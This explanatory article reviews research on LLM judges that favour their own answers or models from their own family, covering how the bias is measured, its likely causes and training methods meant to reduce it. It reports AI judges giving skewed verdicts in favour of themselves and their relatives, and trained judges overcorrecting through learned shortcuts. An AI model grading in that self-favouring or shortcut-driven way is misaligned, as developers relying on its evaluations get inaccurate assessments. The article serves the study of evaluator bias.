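Unlike steering, training changes a judge permanently. It can also target favouritism towards the judge's model family as well as self-preference. Developers can usually avoid having a model grade its own answers, but they often have it grade other models from its family, and several studies have found that judges favour those models too. However, two recent methods for training fairer judges come from studies that measured neither self-preference nor family favouritism.

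### How much judges favour their relatives

In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour their own model family, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). They collected one answer from each family to each of 194 open-ended prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders. This gave 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges, or 9,312 verdicts. If a judge picked different answers in the two orders, each answer got half a vote.

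The number of extra votes a judge gives its own family over the others is a poor measure of bias. By this measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge did not favour its family at all, but these scores closely followed the strength of each family's answers (a correlation of 0.95). Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. The table shows the percentage of votes that each family's answers received.

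| Family | From its own judge | From the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

All four judges favoured their own family, by 6.7 points on average. The obvious measure had not shown the Yi judge's favouritism because Yi's answers were the weakest. As a further check on quality, two people compared 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written them, and they agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to the statistical analysis did not weaken the effect.

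The average of 6.7 points probably understates how strongly judges favour models from their own family when their verdict doesn't depend on answer order. The judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped, and those pairs were scored as half votes, which cannot show favouritism. On the remaining pairs the average was 21.1 points, but these are a selected sample, with many more from Qwen than from Gemma.

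Awuni and colleagues write that no judge saw its own answers, but this seems to conflict with one of their checks. Each family had one large and one small model. The large models judged the answers in the main test, and the small models judged the same answers in the check. If these models also wrote the answers, at least one set of judges must have seen some of its own. The check gave an average of 6.6 points, so it may have made little difference whether a judge saw its own answer or one from another model in its family. This is only a guess, because the judges also differed in size.

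### Comparisons with human scores and objective tests

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the standard. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. The same nine models then scored all 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and conciseness, and three trained annotators scored each answer too. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores, leaving out a term for differences between the qualities:

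judge's score = leniency + β × human score + self-bias + family bias

Leniency is how generously the judge scores in general, and β is how closely its scores follow the human scores. The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when another model in its family did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers and those of other models in their families higher than the human scores predicted, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than predicted.

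This method depends on the human scores capturing all of an answer's quality, because the equation has no separate term for how good each author is. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If GPT-4o's answers have merits that the annotators missed, a fair GPT-4o judge that gave credit for them would seem to overrate itself. This might explain why strong models such as GPT-4o showed a positive bias and Llama 3 8B a negative one. It fits GPT-3.5 less well, since that model also favoured itself. Awuni and colleagues' comparison between judges avoids most of this problem because all their judges saw the same answers.

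*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* avoids human scores by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether a piece of code passes a test. Twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each criterion as met or not met. The study then counted false passes, where a judge marked a failed criterion as met:

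family ratio = false-pass rate for relatives ÷ false-pass rate for unrelated models

Neither rate includes the judge's own answers. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The study also computes a self ratio, using the judge's own answers instead of those of other models in its family, and reports similar results for both ratios.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the self ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about 1 for two of the three Gemma models. On the simpler instruction-following test, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two significantly so.

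GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because dividing by a very small rate gives a large ratio. Its verdicts on the code were right 97% of the time, so it must seldom have passed other models' failing code. A judge that passes 10% of its own failing code and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20. GPT-5 probably also fails mostly on difficult tests, where any judge might miss the error, although the study reports that favouritism remains after it controls for difficulty.

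Models can also be related through training data without sharing a developer. In the preference leakage experiments, Li and colleagues found that judges favoured small models trained on the judges' own answers. The bias was stronger for smaller student models and for certain types of question, and they consider it especially hard to detect on subjective questions. A judge from another company may therefore still favour a developer's model if that model was trained on the judge's answers.

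### Why a judge may favour relatives it does not recognise

Suppose a small Llama model judges the lighthouse answers, and a larger Llama model wrote Answer 1. The two models probably learned from much of the same text, so they may misread the story in the same way. The judge would then choose Answer 1 because it agrees with that reading. If developers trained both models on similar example answers, the models may also write alike, and the judge may prefer that style. The judge could favour Answer 1 for either reason without any idea of who wrote it.

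Awuni and colleagues found some evidence that predictability contributes to judges' preference for their own model family. They measured the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from models in the judge's family and −1.38 for others, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. When they added this difference to their statistical model, which already controlled for quality, style and length, the coefficient for being in the same family fell from 0.299 to 0.116. This is a drop in the odds ratio favouring same-family answers from 1.35 to 1.12.

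Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the fall in the coefficient to mean that predictability causes 61% of family favouritism. A shared style could make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. The judge could also find good answers easier to predict. A significant family effect remained after the adjustment, possibly because of shared opinions or because 400 characters are too few to measure predictability well. A general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict the votes, but it would largely miss features such as lists and headings.

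The judges probably did not explicitly recognise their relatives. Bai and colleagues found that models could not name the author of a text from a list, and the judges in the preference leakage experiments could not pick out their own students' answers. If predictable wording, familiar style and shared opinions can make a judge favour a relative, they should also make it favour itself, since these features are even stronger in its own answers. Training that only stopped a judge from recognising its own text might therefore leave much of the favouritism in place. Training on verdicts could in principle reduce favouritism whatever its cause.

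### Three ways to train on verdicts

All three usual methods need comparisons whose right verdict is known. In the lighthouse example, the right verdict is "Answer 2", and Model A, which wrote Answer 1, gives that verdict a probability of 0.2.

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher shows Model A the comparison together with the right verdict, often with a written explanation, and adjusts the weights to make that verdict more likely. The loss to reduce is

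loss = −log P(right verdict)

The loss is about 1.6 at a probability of 0.2, and falls to 0.5 if training raises the probability to 0.6.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a pair of verdicts on the same comparison, here "Answer 2" as the wanted verdict and "Answer 1" as the unwanted one. It also keeps a copy of the untrained judge as a reference:

loss = −log σ(β [log(p₊/r₊) − log(p₋/r₋)])

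Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the judge in training gives to the wanted and unwanted verdicts, r₊ and r₋ are the probabilities given by its untrained reference copy, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant the researcher chooses. At the start the two judges are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the probability of the wanted verdict from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of the unwanted one from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.15 when β is 1. Comparing the judge with the reference copy discourages larger changes than the examples require.

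In reinforcement learning, the judge writes out its own reasoning and verdict, and the researcher rewards it only if the verdict is right. Both of the recent methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the judge try each comparison several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If Model A tries four times and picks Answer 2 once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the correct attempt more likely. If Model A picks Answer 1 all four times, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from the comparison, which is one reason to start with some supervised examples.

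### Two trained judges

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, used all three methods in turn on small Qwen3-VL models. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who tested pairs of equal quality.) Supervised examples first taught the judge to follow explicit criteria. In the DPO stage, the researchers varied irrelevant features, such as the order, length and formatting of the answers, so that the judge would learn to ignore them. Finally, GRPO rewarded the judge for verdicts that fitted the reference scores, so that it would reach the same conclusion whether it scored answers separately or compared them.

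The 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the DPO stage it reached 75.7%, so that stage added about one percentage point. The paper lists the model that produced an answer among the cues a fair judge should ignore, but does not test whether the trained judge favours its own answers or those of other Qwen models. It also does not report separate results for order, length or formatting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from less bias and how much from better judging in general.

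*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a March 2026 study, measures individual biases and includes a training method for judges that write out their verdicts.

1. Take a question with two answers, one of which is known to be better.
2. Have GPT-4o write extra wrong answers with an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as a citation or a confident tone. For some biases, change the prompt instead, for example by adding that most people prefer the worse answer.
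3. Have GPT-4o check that the better answer is still better, and discard the cases where it is not. This removed 11.9% of them.
4. Train the judge on about 100 examples of each bias, with reasoning written by GPT-4o.
5. Use GRPO with four attempts per comparison. A right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the judge loses half a point if its reply is in the wrong format.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. The last column is the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a misleading cue.

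| Training | Correct on ordinary pairs | Correct with misleading cue | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Supervised examples only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 |
| Both, without misleading cues | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Both, with misleading cues | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

Reinforcement learning on misleading cues clearly produced most of the improvement. But none of the study's twelve biases is self-preference or family favouritism. They include length, citations, confident wording, position, gender and race.

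The method does not transfer easily to self-preference either. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a researcher can add most biasing features to an answer, but not the fact that the judge wrote it. A name label is easy to add, but judges also favour their own answers without labels. Training against self-preference would require pairs in which the judge wrote one of the answers. An answer key would supply the right verdicts. Barzdukas and colleagues did something similar with their DPO-trained judge, using gold judges instead of a key.

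### Training two models on the same data

*Beyond the Surface* measured self-preference after changing how models were trained, although it did not train them on verdicts. It trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversation dataset, UltraChat-200k, which was meant to make the two models write and judge more alike. Each model then compared its own answers with the other's on AlpacaEval.

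| Versions of the two models | Llama's DBG score | Qwen's DBG score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shared training | 10.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| After shared training | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Developers' own Instruct versions | 6.1 | 7.6 | 13.7 |

The paper attributes the scores in the top row to the Instruct versions, but it gives those versions different scores a few lines later, so the top row probably belongs to the base models.

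The sum of the scores does not depend on the gold judges, so its fall from 12.6 to 3.2 means that the two judges' verdicts came much closer together. The judges may have acquired similar tastes, or their answers may have become so similar that there was less to favour. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the training changed both how the models judged and what they wrote. The experiment also tested the two models only against each other. Both models learned from the same conversations, so they might now favour that style over a third model's, in which case the training would have given them a shared family bias.

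Models built on the same base can also differ in self-preference after different training. *Beyond the Surface* compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, each judging its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's. The ordinary Instruct version had a DBG score of 2.6, a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.6. With 500 questions, these scores correspond to net differences of 13, 24 and 3 verdicts. The answers also differed greatly in quality, so the scores are weak evidence about any particular kind of training.

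### Training a judge not to recognise itself

A more direct test of the self-recognition hypothesis would be to train a judge until it could no longer recognise its own text, then check whether it still favoured that text. The training experiments by Panickssery and colleagues and by St. Amand and colleagues mainly made models better at recognising their own text instead, and those models generally came to prefer it more.

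This result does not show that making a model worse at recognising its own text would make it favour that text less. Teaching a model to recognise its text may give it a new reason to favour that text, even if it previously favoured it for other reasons. The GPT-3.5 copy that learned to pick longer summaries comes closest to the reverse case, but it claimed and preferred its own summaries less often because it was picking by length.

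A better experiment would train the judge on single texts, so that it did not learn a habit of choosing one kind of answer over another. The researcher would train it until its replies about authorship were no better than chance, then have it compare answers to new questions. A drop in harmful self-preference would support the hypothesis, provided the judge still preferred better answers as often as before. If self-preference did not change, recognition might not matter, or the judge might have learned only to deny authorship while still reacting to its own style. To investigate the second possibility, the researcher could check whether an authorship direction like the one Ackerman and Panickssery found in Llama still separated the judge's own texts from other texts.

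### Judges that overcorrect

Training can replace favouritism with the opposite bias. The results in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* suggest this, although the paper presents them as a success. Before training, misleading cues lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4%. After training, the judge was more accurate with misleading cues (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). A judge that had learned to ignore the cues should do about equally well in both cases. This one probably learned that an answer with a citation or a confident tone is likely to be wrong.

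That rule works in the test because most of the cues there favour the wrong answer, as they do in training. Outside the test, good answers also contain citations. On four general benchmarks, the judge trained with misleading cues scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than one that had the same training without them. When the researchers increased the examples with misleading cues from a quarter as many as the ordinary examples to an equal number, agreement with the reference labels on one benchmark fell from 60.7% to 53.2%, and the judge became no more resistant to the cues.

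Overcorrection could do more harm with self-preference, because a strong judge's own answer is often the better one. If Model A were trained only on pairs where its own answer was wrong, it could get a perfect training score by always choosing the other answer. A milder imbalance would also distort its verdicts. In an invented example, suppose Model A's answer is better in 60% of real comparisons but only 20% of the training pairs. The odds in its favour are 1.5 in real use and 0.25 in training, a sixfold difference. In a real case where Model A's answer has a 75% chance of being better, the odds are 3 to 1. A judge that had fully learned the training odds would treat them as 1 to 2 and choose the other answer.

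To avoid this, the researcher can include pairs in which the judge was right to choose its own answer, in about the same proportion as in real use. The DPO training by Barzdukas and colleagues included such pairs and damaged far fewer correct verdicts than steering did. A proxy baseline would show whether the training had overcorrected. If Model A votes for its own wrong answers much less often than for equally wrong answers by other models, it has acquired a bias against itself.

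### Favouritism in the training labels

When another model supplies the verdicts a judge is trained to give, the judge may learn that model's biases. In the DPO stage, Yang and colleagues took the preferred verdict from a stronger "teacher" judge and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one, according to the appendix to *FairJudge*. If the teacher favours its own family, the student learns to favour that family too. A test of the student's self-preference would not reveal this, because the student would be favouring the teacher's family rather than its own.

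GPT-4o has an even larger role in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. It wrote many of the wrong answers, checked them and supplied the example reasoning. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured its own answers and those of its model family, and the new judge may have learned this preference from it. The judge may instead have learned to mark down GPT-4o's style, because the answers GPT-4o wrote for its training were always the losing ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* did not test for either effect.

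The study checked whether GPT-4o was too lenient with its own work by repeating the checking step with a large Qwen3 model. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the cases, and the study concludes that the choice of checker matters little. But GPT-4o kept 88.1% of the cases, so if the comparison covered all of them, a checker that kept everything would have agreed with GPT-4o more often than the Qwen model did. A small human check is more reassuring, since two doctoral students reviewed 100 of the cases that GPT-4o had kept and concluded that the better answer was still better in 96.

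For questions with an answer key, researchers do not need a teacher model. For other questions, they could take the majority vote of judges from several families. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a committee of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, but it still showed some self-preference. Leaving out the criteria the judges disagreed on most also helped. A committee's labels could still reflect biases common to all the families, such as a preference for long answers.

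### New opponents and new tasks

A judge can also learn to avoid favouritism in the situations it trained on but not in others. Barzdukas and colleagues trained their judge on comparisons between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. The judge could have learned that GPT-3.5's style usually wins, which would not reduce its favouritism when comparing its work with Claude's or judging programming tasks.

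The evidence from the two newer methods is mixed. Yang and colleagues tested their judge partly on a benchmark from the same source as its training data, and a good result there is weak evidence of how it would do in new situations. But the judge also improved on the separate set with human labels. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, GPT-4o created the misleading answers for training, while Gemini models rewrote and checked those in the test, so the judge had not just learned GPT-4o's style. However, the training and test data covered the same biases.

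The same study trained a judge on OffsetBias, an earlier dataset of wrong answers with generally appealing qualities. That judge lost 20.5% of its correct verdicts to misleading cues, compared with 20.7% for the judge trained with GRPO but without such examples. The training methods differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but resistance to one set of misleading features may not carry over to another. A judge trained to ignore citations and length may still favour its own model family.

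The design by Awuni and colleagues could provide a suitable test. A researcher could train a Qwen judge on comparisons between Qwen and Gemma answers, then have it compare Qwen answers with Llama and Yi answers on a different kind of task. If the training worked, the judge would prefer Qwen's answers about as often as judges from the other families do. If it preferred them less often, that would mean it had overcorrected.
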